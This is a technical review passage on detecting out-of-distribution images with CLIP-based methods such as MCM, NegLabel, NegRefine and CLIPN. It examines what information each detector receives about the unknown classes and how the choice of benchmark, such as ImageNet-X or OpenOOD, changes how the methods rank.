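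It is less clear how much of the criticism applies to CLIP. The objection about missing features should be weaker, because CLIP learned from captions that mention both cats and dogs, which encouraged it to distinguish them. The objection about confidence still applies in a different form. Under the label-set definition, the detector needs to establish whether any listed name applies to the image, but MCM measures whether one listed name fits better than the others. If a picture shows two listed objects that match their names equally well, neither name can get more than half the probability, and the detector may reject the picture as unknown. The opposite error can occur with the Great Pyrenees. If "dalmatian" is the only dog listed among vehicles and furniture, it will probably fit far better than the other names, and the score may be high enough for the detector to accept the Great Pyrenees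 as in-distribution.

Li and colleagues also tested what they regard as the most natural fix, an additional class for "anything else". They trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The examples of the unknown have to represent whatever will turn up later. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply such examples in a setting like driving, where the unknown object is different each time.

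## Deciding what the detector may be told

A list of class names determines which images count as OOD, but not what else a detector may use to find them. Papers usually describe a detector as either "zero-shot" or "few-shot". A zero-shot detector has the names of the ID classes but no images of them. A few-shot detector also has some labelled images of each class, commonly between 1 and 16. Both terms refer only to images of the ID classes, so a zero-shot detector may still have a dictionary, a language model, millions of other captioned images or even the names of the OOD classes.

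Papers also call some detectors "zero-shot" even though they involve training. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several detectors under a heading for zero-shot methods that require no training, but two of them, ZOC and CLIPN, involve training an extra network on captioned images. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) defines zero-shot detection as having no data for fine-tuning CLIP or adjusting its prompts, yet its zero-shot comparison includes the same two methods. "Few-shot" training can also use many images, since 16 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes 16,000 labelled images.

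### Class names only

MCM, the detector by Ming and colleagues, needs the least information. If $s_i(x)$ is CLIP's cosine similarity between the image $x$ and the $i$-th of $K$ class names, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1, a hundred times the value CLIP uses for classification. At that temperature all the exponentials are nearly equal, so with 100 class names every score is close to 0.01. Only the ranking of the images matters. When the similarities are close together, the denominator is roughly $K$ times $e^{\bar s}$, where $\bar s$ is the average similarity, and so

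$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx \tfrac{1}{K}\,e^{\,s_{\max}-\bar s}$$

MCM measures how much more similar an image is to its best-matching class name than to the average class name. This works better than using the highest similarity alone, which is often about as high for unknown images as for known ones. With ImageNet as the known classes, MCM had an AUROC of 90.77%, compared with 83.59% for the highest similarity alone.

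Ming and colleagues see an advantage in MCM needing no information about the unknown classes, because in many applications nobody can predict what those classes will be. The drawback is that the score stays the same even if an unlisted word would describe the image far better than any listed one.

### Borrowing words from a dictionary

NegLabel, the method by Jiang and colleagues, adds thousands of dictionary words that unknown images can match instead. These words are its negative labels. With $M$ of them, and $\tilde s_j(x)$ for the image's similarity to the $j$-th, the score is

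$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=0.01$. This is the share of the softmax probability that goes to the ID names taken together. A picture that shows two listed objects is no longer a problem, because both names add to the score, whereas under MCM they compete. In practice the change from a maximum to a sum made little difference. Without the other refinements described below, it raised AUROC from 93.46% to 93.76% but also raised FPR95 from 27.48% to 28.19%.

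The negative labels come from WordNet, in four steps:

1. Collect WordNet's nouns and adjectives, which number in the tens of thousands.
2. Put each word, and each ID name, into a short phrase and compute its text embedding with CLIP.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate word to every ID name, as the negative of their cosine similarity, and take the 5th percentile of these distances. With 1,000 ID names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest name.
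4. Keep the 10,000 candidates for which this distance is largest.

Mining uses no images and takes a few minutes. The percentile in the third step stops a few unusual ID names from distorting the measurement.

An invented example shows how the score behaves. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 to two ID names, and of 0.18 and 0.17 to two distant negative labels. Dividing by 0.01 gives exponents of 24, 22, 18 and 17, so

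$$S=\frac{e^{24}+e^{22}}{e^{24}+e^{22}+e^{18}+e^{17}}\approx 0.997$$

and the detector would accept the image as known. Now suppose that the image really shows an unlisted object, and that someone adds its correct name, which has a similarity of 0.30. The new term $e^{30}$ is about 400 times as large as $e^{24}$, and the score drops to

$$S=\frac{e^{24}+e^{22}}{e^{24}+e^{22}+e^{18}+e^{17}+e^{30}}\approx 0.003$$

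MCM would give the image a score of about 0.505 in both cases. NegLabel does not require the exact name, because even a related word with a similarity of 0.26 would lower the score to about 0.13. But if nothing in the vocabulary fits the image, the negative labels do not help.

The example follows the basic formula, but by default NegLabel divides its 10,000 words into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the results. Grouping is meant to limit the damage when a negative label happens to match a known image. One matching word affects only its own group and lowers the average by about 0.01, so rejecting an image takes related words in many groups. On the popular ImageNet benchmark, grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40% and raised AUROC to 94.21%. MCM had an FPR95 of 43.93% and an AUROC of 90.82% in the same comparison.

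### How many words, and from where

Jiang and colleagues give a statistical argument for using many negative labels. Suppose each of $M$ negative labels matches a known image with probability $p_1$ and an unknown image with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the others. A known image then matches $Mp_1$ labels on average, and an unknown image matches $Mp_2$. The gap between these averages grows in proportion to $M$, while the random spread around them grows only with $\sqrt{M}$, so adding labels should separate the two groups better.

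The argument cannot hold indefinitely, because additional words increasingly repeat the meaning of earlier ones or come closer to the known classes. The results on the ImageNet benchmark, as average AUROC, show where it stops:

| Negative labels | Chosen by distance | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 90.27% |
| 1,000 | 91.60% | 91.67% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 92.01% |
| 50,000 | 92.70% | 92.16% |

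Using only the 100 most distant words is barely better than guessing, because those words are far from the unknown images as well as the known ones. Choosing words by distance helps only when the list is long enough to include some that describe real unknown objects.

The source of the words also matters. When titles of English Wikipedia articles replaced WordNet, AUROC fell to 88.16%, below that of MCM, which uses no negative labels. The phrase around each word matters too. AUROC was 91.34% with "A photo of a" and 94.21% with "The nice", the wording that NegLabel uses. Jiang and colleagues ran these comparisons on the benchmark itself, with its OOD images. To the extent that they chose the final settings from such comparisons, the detector relied on some information about the OOD images, even though it never trained on them.

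### Words that should not be in the vocabulary

A mined vocabulary can contain the names of the classes that the test treats as unknown. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so when a benchmark uses one part of ImageNet as known and another as unknown, the unknown names are among the words that can be mined from WordNet. Something similar seems to happen with iNaturalist's plant pictures. The negative labels that Ansari and colleagues quote include "tickseed sunflower", "corn marigold" and "velvetleaf". NegLabel reached an AUROC of 99.49% on iNaturalist, compared with 94.59% for MCM, but its lead was smaller on the scenes of Places, at 91.64% compared with 90.31%. With only 200 mined words, NegLabel reached 99.23% on iNaturalist and 85.15% on Places. These results would be expected if the words farthest from ImageNet's class names included many plants.

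This is fair, since anyone who installs such a detector can use the same dictionary. But the result on plants depends on the dictionary having good words for them, and it may be weak evidence of how the detector would handle a newly designed machine part that has no entry in WordNet.

The opposite fault is a negative label that describes a *known* class. Ansari and colleagues examined the vocabulary of CSP, a successor to NegLabel that combines adjectives with general nouns to make labels such as "pinnate-leaved item". They found three ways in which this vocabulary made images of known classes look unknown.

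The first is a sub-type of a known class. For one ImageNet picture of a daisy, the ID names with the highest similarity were "daisy" (0.319) and "pinwheel" (0.262). The negative labels "blue-eyed african daisy" and "african daisy" scored 0.348 and 0.342, because CLIP tends to score more specific descriptions higher. If these four were the only labels, the NegLabel formula would give the picture a score of about 0.03. The mining rule probably contributes. It compares each candidate with roughly the 50th-nearest ID name, so a word can be very close to "daisy" and still count as distant if ImageNet has few other flowers.

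Proper nouns caused the second fault. A picture of a beach had a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" but 0.315 to "costa rica" and 0.306 to "tobago", although it came from neither place. The third fault arose when a negative label was correct. For a picture of a bee on a flower, "tickseed sunflower" (0.319) scored higher than "bee" (0.302).

NegRefine, Ansari and colleagues' revised method, uses the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to remove negative labels that are proper nouns or subcategories of any of their ten closest ID names. They judged WordNet's own hierarchy too unreliable for this, partly because it puts "african daisy" on the same level as "daisy". The filter removed 1,749 proper nouns (20.6% of CSP's labels) and 307 subcategories (3.6%). They argue that removing the proper nouns loses little, because an out-of-distribution picture of Tobago should also match a general word such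 as "island".

Filtering cannot solve the problem of the bee, since "tickseed sunflower" is a perfectly good negative label. For such pictures NegRefine joins an ID name and a negative label into one phrase, $t_{ij}$, such as "bee and tickseed sunflower". It then checks whether the phrase fits better than the negative label $\tilde y_j$ alone:

$$S_{\text{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{\text{sim}(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau}+e^{\text{sim}(x,\,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

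The maximum runs over the five best ID names and the five best negative labels, and the final score is $S_{\text{NegLabel}}+2S_{\text{MM}}$. Adding the bee raises the similarity from 0.319 to 0.344, which gives this pair a value of 0.92. In an unknown picture that Ansari and colleagues use for contrast, the similarity rises by only 0.0158, but the value is still 0.83, fairly close to the first.

On average across four test sets, the filter alone lowered CSP's FPR95 by 2.59 percentage points and the new score alone lowered it by 2.77. Together they lowered it by 4.35 points, to 30.12%, and raised AUROC from 89.97% to 91.79%. With the new score in place, removing the 307 sub-types lowered FPR95 by 0.88 points, more than the 0.61 points from removing the 1,749 proper nouns. NegRefine does not remove the names of the unknown test classes, since doing so would defeat the purpose of the negative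 labels, which is to match unknown images.

### Outlier names written to order

A language model can also replace the dictionary, as in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In this method, called EOE, the language model receives the ID names and proposes names of classes that might appear as outliers, and CLIP then compares each image with both sets. The proposed names can be much closer to the known classes than NegLabel's deliberately distant words, which should help with near-OOD images. However, EOE uses different prompts for near and far outliers, so whoever writes the prompt also tells the detector what kind of outlier to expect.

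ZOC, an earlier method, generates a separate list of candidate names for unknown classes for each image. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced both ZOC and the term "zero-shot OOD detection", which it defines as detection using only the names of the known classes. ZOC uses a text generator, trained on the captioned photographs of MS-COCO, to describe an image from its CLIP embedding. At each position in the description, it keeps the 35 or so most probable words instead of only the best one. All these words become candidate names, and the image's OOD score is the share of softmax probability they receive.

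The candidates do not have to include the image's true class. In one example, the image showed a boat, which was not a known class. The generator did not propose "boat", but its other words drew enough probability away from the known names for ZOC to detect the image as unknown. Across five benchmarks of small images, ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for the maximum softmax probability from the same CLIP model.

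Ming and colleagues object that nothing prevents the generated words from overlapping with the ID names. One of ZOC's errors is consistent with this objection. "Espresso" was a known class, but for one espresso picture the generated words, including "coffee", received most of the probability, so the picture looked unknown. This error resembles NegLabel's with African daisies, except that the unwanted word here is more general than the known class rather than more specific.

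### Training CLIP to understand "no"

In 2021, Fort and colleagues tried an approach that needs no search for outlier names and is close to asking CLIP whether a picture does *not* show a dog. They put "the opposite of" in front of each CIFAR-100 class name and used the result as a label for unknown images. AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 61.37%, lower than the 69.49% that CLIP reached with the plain class names.

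Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, also found that CLIP fails to match images with negated descriptions. To correct this, their model, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder, which begins as a copy of CLIP's and learns from phrases such as "a photo without a dog". For each training image, the negated version of its own caption is false, while the negated captions of other images are true, though irrelevant. The encoder learns to match the image with the true captions and not the false one. They trained it for ten epochs on CC-3M, a collection of about three million captioned images.

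At test time CLIPN computes two numbers for each ID class $i$: the usual softmax probability $p_i$, and the probability $p_i^{\text{no}}$ that the negated phrase fits the image better than the ordinary one. The more successful of its two scores is

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,(1-p_i^{\text{no}})$$

In the Great Pyrenees example, "dalmatian" might receive 90% of the softmax probability because it is the only dog on the list. If the phrase "without a dalmatian" then receives a probability of 80% when compared with the name alone, this class contributes only $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ to the score, and the detector can reject the image even though the list has no word for what it shows.

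On the ImageNet benchmark, CLIPN reached an AUROC of 93.10%, compared with 90.76% for MCM. Some of this gain may come from CLIPN's use of a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a newer and larger collection of images. The MCM result comes from the original paper, which used OpenAI's model.

CLIPN is zero-shot in the sense that it uses no labelled images of the known classes. But it needs extra training on CC-3M, a broad collection whose captions can easily mention both the known and the unknown classes of a benchmark. The same is true of CLIP's own pretraining data. The extra training makes CLIPN a different kind of method from MCM, which any user can run on an unmodified model.

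### A few images of the known classes

Few-shot methods use a few labelled ID images, usually to learn a prompt that replaces the fixed words around a class name. Instead of "a photo of a", the text encoder receives a series of numbers, which are tuned until the labelled images match their class names well. A prompt tuned only for classification may not be any better at detecting OOD images, so these methods also need some substitute for OOD images during training.

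LoCoOp, which Miyai, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses parts of the ID images as a substitute for OOD images. Ansari and colleagues summarise the method as treating the irrelevant parts of ID images as signals of the unknown. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, the grass can serve as an example of something outside the ID classes. The user supplies no OOD images, but the training photos may show objects that the test counts as unknown.

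*Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out of Distribution Detection* (2024) introduced NegPrompt, which learns prompts with meanings opposed to each known class. An image that resembles these negative prompts is probably OOD. They serve a similar purpose to CLIPN's negated phrases, but NegPrompt learns them from a small set of ID images.

Unlike MCM, learned prompts require training, and the user may change the list of known classes afterward. A closed-vocabulary test uses the same known classes in training and testing, while an open-vocabulary test adds known classes for which the detector had no training images. NegPrompt's negative prompts transfer to new class names, and it outperformed earlier prompt-learning methods in both kinds of test.

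"Open-vocabulary" can describe two different tests. The new list of classes may *extend* the old one, as when a detector trained on images of 100 classes has to recognise those and 900 more. Good results on the original classes can then hide poor results on the new ones. Or the new list may *replace* the old one, as when a detector trained on pets has to work on cars, and then only learning that transfers to the new classes can help. A paper that reports an open-vocabulary result should specify which test it used and ideally give separate figures for the classes with and without training images.

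Whether more information about the known classes improves detection can depend on the score. Ming and colleagues trained a new final layer for a large CLIP model on labelled ImageNet images, which raised its accuracy from about 73% to 84%. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, this classifier had an FPR95 of 53.71%, worse than the 38.17% that MCM achieved without any training images. The energy score, which uses the classifier's logits without turning them into probabilities, lowered the trained classifier's FPR95 to 29.42%.

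### Learning from the test images

Some detectors use the images they have already scored to update their estimate of what the unknowns look like. NegLabel's vocabulary, by contrast, is fixed before the first image arrives and may fit the actual unknowns badly. AdaNeg, which builds on NegLabel, and CoEvo, a method from 2026, both adapt during testing. Neither needs labels for the test images, so such methods usually count as zero-shot.

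CoEvo reports a 1.33% gain in AUROC and a 45.98% reduction in FPR95 over negative-label baselines. The FPR95 figure is almost certainly relative, because NegLabel's FPR95 on the ImageNet benchmark is 25.40% and could not fall by 46 percentage points. A relative cut of 45.98% would bring it to 13.7%. The AUROC gain could be absolute or relative, but either would raise NegLabel's 94.21% to about 95.5%.

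A fixed detector gives an image the same score whatever else is in the test. An adaptive detector may not, for two reasons.

- **Order.** An unknown image at the beginning of the test meets a detector that has learned nothing yet, while the same image near the end meets one that may have seen hundreds like it. Early mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If the detector takes some unusual dalmatians for unknowns, it may become more inclined to reject the next dalmatian.
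- **Mix.** Benchmarks usually pair the known images with one OOD dataset at a time, and that dataset may make up a large part of the test. A detector that meets thousands of texture close-ups in a row can learn that "unknown" means texture. A camera in use might see one unknown object in ten thousand images, and a different one each time.

Adaptation is still legitimate, because a deployed system receives a stream of images. But an average over one shuffled order and one proportion of unknown images is weak evidence of how the system will perform in deployment. A better evaluation would repeat the test with several orders and proportions, including a stream that contains no unknown images for a long time, and would combine different OOD datasets in a single run.

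### Supplying the names of the unknown classes

The most direct way to help the detector is to tell it what the unknown classes are. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 as known and the ten names of CIFAR-10 as unknown, and used the total probability of the known names as the score. NegLabel uses the same formula, but with mined words instead of the true names of the unknown classes. AUROC rose from 69.49% to 94.68% (94.8% in the paper's introduction). For photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.05% to 99.67%.

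The images and the model were the same with and without the ten extra names, so CLIP's image embeddings must have contained most of the information needed to separate the two datasets. The first result was poor largely because the detector had no names for the unknown images. This is the best evidence for the idea behind NegLabel and EOE. Researchers have since run a similar experiment with the true labels of another test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k.

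Fort and colleagues also tried giving a detector a few *images* of the unknown classes, which they call few-shot outlier exposure. With ten images, one per CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC of their fine-tuned Vision Transformer rose from about 96% to 98.70%. In most later papers, "few-shot" refers instead to images of the known classes.

Ordered roughly by how directly they can inform the detector about the unknown classes, the settings are:

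| Given besides CLIP and the ID names | Examples | Usual label | How information about the unknown classes can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | MCM | Zero-shot | Only through the choice of settings |
| A dictionary | NegLabel, NegRefine | Zero-shot | The dictionary may contain their names |
| A language model's suggestions | EOE | Zero-shot | The model may guess their names |
| Training on other captioned images | ZOC, CLIPN | Zero-shot | The images and captions may include them |
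| A few ID images | LoCoOp, NegPrompt | Few-shot | They may appear in the background |
| The test images as they arrive | AdaNeg, CoEvo | Zero-shot | The test images show them |
| The OOD class names | Fort and colleagues | Zero-shot | Directly |
| A few OOD images | Fort and colleagues | Few-shot outlier exposure | Directly |

Researchers objected almost at once to supplying the OOD names. Esmaeilpour and colleagues called it impractical in real-world settings and left the method out of their comparison. Ming and colleagues wrote that such a list is usually not feasible to obtain. They also pointed out that softmax turns any set of numbers into probabilities, so the share assigned to the OOD names is not necessarily the probability that the image is OOD.

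Fort and colleagues had a narrower use in mind, where someone may know the names of the likely outliers but have no pictures of them. They argue similarly for using outlier images. A team that needs very reliable detection may be willing to collect a few examples, and a regularly retrained system can learn from outliers it has already encountered.

Both sides have a point, because they are thinking of different uses. The owners of a wildlife camera that has to identify five species of deer know that walkers, dogs, sheep and tractors will also pass by, and it would be foolish not to give the detector those names. A photo service that accepts uploads from anybody has no comparable list. For such a service, a result obtained with the true OOD names is misleading, and ranking it beside MCM's would be unfair.

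The experiment is also easier than the wildlife camera's task. The detector was given the name of every unknown class in the test, which makes the problem close to ordinary classification with 110 classes. The camera will eventually photograph something that nobody thought of. A realistic test would name only some of the unknown classes and report results for the named and unnamed ones separately.

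## Choosing the known and unknown classes

The choice of unknown classes can affect a result more than the choice of detector. Ming and colleagues gave CLIP the names of 200 bird species and tested MCM on images of plants, scenes and textures, where its average AUROC was 98.66%. It was 67.51% when Cao and colleagues listed only half of those species and used the other half as unknown classes.

Ming and colleagues took the known and unknown classes from different datasets, which was the usual practice when researchers began using CLIP for out-of-distribution detection. Splitting the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, as Cao and colleagues did, has since become more common because detectors were approaching the maximum score on the paired datasets and because photographs from different datasets differ in more than the classes they show.

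### Plants, scenes and textures

Huang and Li's popular benchmark, which pairs ImageNet-1k with iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, was hard at first. With conventional classifiers, MSP averaged an AUROC of 79.29%, and their own detector, MOS, reached 90.11%.

Ming and colleagues reused the same four OOD sets for CLIP and varied the known classes. Their averages for MCM were:

| Known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
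|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 99.89% | 0.08% |
| ImageNet-10 | 99.78% | 0.33% |
| Cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets) | 99.62% | 1.70% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 99.43% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet-20 | 99.32% | 2.60% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 98.66% | 7.09% |
| ImageNet-100 (a random sample of classes) | 94.48% | 32.58% |
| ImageNet-1k | 90.77% | 42.74% |

A test that only requires telling cars from forests is too easy to distinguish good detectors from mediocre ones. The test is harder when the known classes come from ImageNet-1k, partly because a long and varied list of classes is more likely to include one that resembles an unknown image. For example, ImageNet-1k has a class called "lakeside", and many of the unknown images are landscapes.

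Even with ImageNet-1k as the known classes, detectors have little room to improve on some of the test sets. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel with a large version of CLIP reaches an AUROC of 99.71% on iNaturalist and 90.55% on Textures, with an average of 94.77%. Raising this average further would mostly require better results on scenes and textures, which are a small and rather odd sample of what a camera might record.

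### Ten classes against twenty

Ming and colleagues also built a harder test from ImageNet. ImageNet-10 imitates the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in high resolution and includes a warplane, a sports car, a Siamese cat, a Swiss mountain dog and a container ship. For ImageNet-20, they chose 20 other classes based on distance from the first ten in WordNet, including timber wolf, zebra, canoe, moped and steam locomotive. Either set can serve as the known classes, with the other as the unknown ones.

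This arrangement removes the change of dataset, but it uses only ten or twenty class names, and classes such as zebra and horse are not especially hard to tell apart. MCM reached an AUROC of 98.71% with ImageNet-10 as the known set and 98.09% with ImageNet-20. When scores are this close to 100%, small differences in set-up can decide which method looks best. With ImageNet-20 as the known set, Cao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 13.93% for their method, EOE, better than the 17.40% they measured for MCM. But Ming and colleagues had reported 12.91% for MCM on the same pair of sets, which would put MCM ahead.

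Cao and colleagues' splits of birds, cars, food and pets are much harder. They chose half of the classes in each dataset at random as the known ones. They also ran EOE's score with the true names of the unknown classes, which no real detector would have, to see how much the missing names mattered. The AUROCs were:

| Known / unknown classes | MCM | EOE | CLIPN | EOE's score with true OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
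| Birds, 100 / 100 | 67.51% | 73.41% | 74.65% | 81.42% |
| Cars, 98 / 98 | 68.71% | 71.60% | 82.25% | 83.71% |
| Food, 50 / 51 | 91.75% | 91.96% | 88.89% | 97.79% |
| Pets, 18 / 19 | 84.88% | 90.33% | 86.92% | 95.58% |
| ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, average of both directions | 98.29% | 98.59% | 97.77% | 99.87% |

The last column separates errors caused by missing class names from errors caused by CLIP matching images to names poorly. On ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, giving CLIP the true names removes almost every mistake. On birds, the AUROC stays near 81% even when CLIP has the name of every species in the test. A better list of outlier names cannot fix this, because CLIP does not match bird photographs to species names reliably enough.

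### Larger splits of ImageNet

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) uses WordNet to group ImageNet's classes into larger categories. Besides known and unknown classes, its three protocols include "negative" classes, which a system may train on as examples of what to reject. The unknown classes appear only in the test.

| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
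|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same mixture | 164 of the same mixture |

In P1, known images are hard to classify because the classifier must distinguish between breeds, but unknown images are easy to reject because they don't show animals. In P3, the known classes are more varied and easier to classify, but unknown images are harder to reject because their classes share WordNet ancestors with the known ones. Palechor and colleagues thought ordinary OOD detectors were very unlikely to succeed on P3.

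They compared a plain softmax classifier with two classifiers trained on negative classes. One had an extra class for negatives, and the other learned to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for negative images. These methods worked well on the negative classes used in training but less well on classes absent from it. Li and colleagues later found the same weakness in their experiment with cups and hamsters.

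Palechor and colleagues also object to relying on AUROC alone, because it ignores whether the system classifies accepted images correctly. At each threshold, they instead plot the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images that it accepts. A system that accepts every dog image but confuses all the breeds can have an excellent AUROC but does badly on this curve.

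### Near and far sets in OpenOOD v1.5

Splitting a dataset reduces the number of known classes. Zhang and colleagues considered this a serious drawback, so in *OpenOOD v1.5* they kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and looked for similar unknown classes elsewhere. Their near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images in 980 categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21k, which also contains ImageNet-1k, so its photographs should look much like the known ones. The far-OOD group keeps iNaturalist and Textures and adds OpenImage-O, a varied selection from Google's Open Images.

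Detectors had improved much less on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. ASH, which simplifies a network's internal activations before scoring, beat MSP by 10.5 percentage points of AUROC on far-OOD images but by only 2.2 on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets. MOS, which had led Huang and Li's benchmark, scored below MSP on both groups. The two benchmarks also used different underlying networks, so the choice of test sets may not fully explain MOS's lower ranking.

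Large differences between models can also go undetected on the older test sets. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without captions, and scored each image by its distance to the nearest ID images. DINOv2 performed about as well as NegPrompt on Huang and Li's four sets, but on NINCO and ImageNet-O, another difficult set, its FPR95 was 49.94 percentage points lower than NegPrompt's. Zhao and colleagues think training on captions does little to make CLIP retain fine visual detail, which matters most when the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

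### ImageNet-X

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, returned to splitting ImageNet into known and unknown classes. They wanted more classes than ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 have, and wanted the known and unknown classes to be closer in meaning than in Palechor and colleagues' protocols. They criticise those protocols for a wide gap in meaning, which is much more true of P1, where no unknown class is an animal, than of P3.

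Noda and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-X, splits 1,000 classes using each class's immediate parent in the WordNet hierarchy. The classes have 558 parents in total. Noda and colleagues divided the classes under each parent into two halves, then combined the halves to get 500 known and 500 unknown classes, with 25,000 images in each group. For instance, "Dalmatian" is known and "Great Pyrenees" is unknown.

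Some unknown classes have no such close relative among the known classes. If 558 parents share 1,000 classes, at least 116 parents must have only one class, because two each would make 1,116. A class without siblings can be assigned to either the known or the unknown set, and its nearest relative may be quite distant. ImageNet-X therefore mixes hard comparisons with easier ones.

Noda and colleagues tested nine CLIP-based methods, five zero-shot and four few-shot. The few-shot methods were CoOp, which learns a prompt for classification only; LoCoOp; NegPrompt; and IDPrompt, which also learns prompts for OOD detection. IDPrompt used one image per class, and the other three used 16. The "common" column below pools iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, so it is not the average over Huang and Li's four sets. The "hard" column pools SSB-hard and NINCO, and almost 90% of those images come from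 SSB-hard. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, and the brackets give each method's rank on the two benchmarks compared below.

| Method | Common (rank) | ImageNet-X (rank) | Hard | ImageNet-FS-X | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 94.83 (1) | 72.15 (8) | 70.44 | 68.50 | 53.73 | 78.74 |
| CLIPN | 93.76 (2) | 77.08 (2) | 82.51 | 69.81 | 55.89 | 61.60 |
| LoCoOp | 93.49 (3) | 73.74 (7) | 67.77 | 68.40 | 55.99 | 65.50 |
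| EOE | 93.11 (4) | 77.07 (3) | 67.85 | 71.76 | 55.45 | 62.71 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 (5) | 80.95 (1) | 76.91 | 75.14 | 56.33 | 57.62 |
| CoOp | 92.38 (6) | 76.63 (4) | 67.54 | 69.41 | 56.44 | 71.35 |
| GL-MCM | 92.08 (7) | 75.36 (5) | 67.43 | 70.79 | 52.85 | 72.46 |
| MCM | 90.52 (8) | 74.32 (6) | 63.72 | 68.83 | 52.80 | 76.42 |
| IDPrompt | 90.35 (9) | 67.42 (9) | 60.43 | 62.28 | 51.37 | 60.18 |

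All nine methods score within 4.5 percentage points of one another on the common sets, but the range is 13.5 points on ImageNet-X. The ranking also changes, with NegLabel falling from first to eighth and NegPrompt rising from fifth to first.

NegLabel probably fell because of how it chooses words, which is to keep dictionary words that are far from the known names. With 500 known classes, it measures that distance to roughly the 25th-nearest name, and ImageNet-X has more than 50 known dog breeds. "Great Pyrenees" is close to all of them, so NegLabel would tend to discard the word it needs. CLIPN estimates whether a picture lacks a dalmatian, so it does not need to name the unknown breed. It came second on both the common sets and ImageNet-X.

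### How much the order changes

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two benchmarks agree about the order of the methods. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, then for the common sets and ImageNet-X

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 94}{9\times 80}\approx 0.22$$

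The figure is this report's own calculation from the results of Noda and colleagues, who do not report it. NegLabel alone contributes 49 of the 94, and without it the correlation would be 0.55. Nine methods are also too few for a precise estimate, since even unrelated orders would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.35 by chance. The results suggest that a method's rank on the common sets is a poor guide to its rank on ImageNet-X, but they do not establish that the two orders are unrelated.

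The same calculation gives 0.85 for the common and hard sets, and 0.63 for the hard sets and ImageNet-X. Taking harder unknown classes from other datasets therefore changed the order of the methods less than splitting ImageNet did. Difficulty alone does not explain the change in order, because eight of the nine methods scored lower on the hard sets than on ImageNet-X. Some of SSB-hard's difficulty may come from known objects in its images.

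Noda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, a version that adds changes of style and quality. They conclude that such changes hardly affect the ranking as long as the classes stay the same. But ImageNet-FS-X contains all of ImageNet-X's images, which make up about half of its known images and half of its unknown ones. AUROC compares pairs of known and unknown images, and about a quarter of the pairs in ImageNet-FS-X also appear in ImageNet-X, so some of the correlation comes from this overlap.

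### Should a detector accept a sketch?

If "dalmatian" is in the label set, a pencil sketch of a dalmatian is in-distribution (ID) under the label-set definition, because only the style has changed. Standard benchmarks don't test this case because their images of known classes are ordinary photographs.

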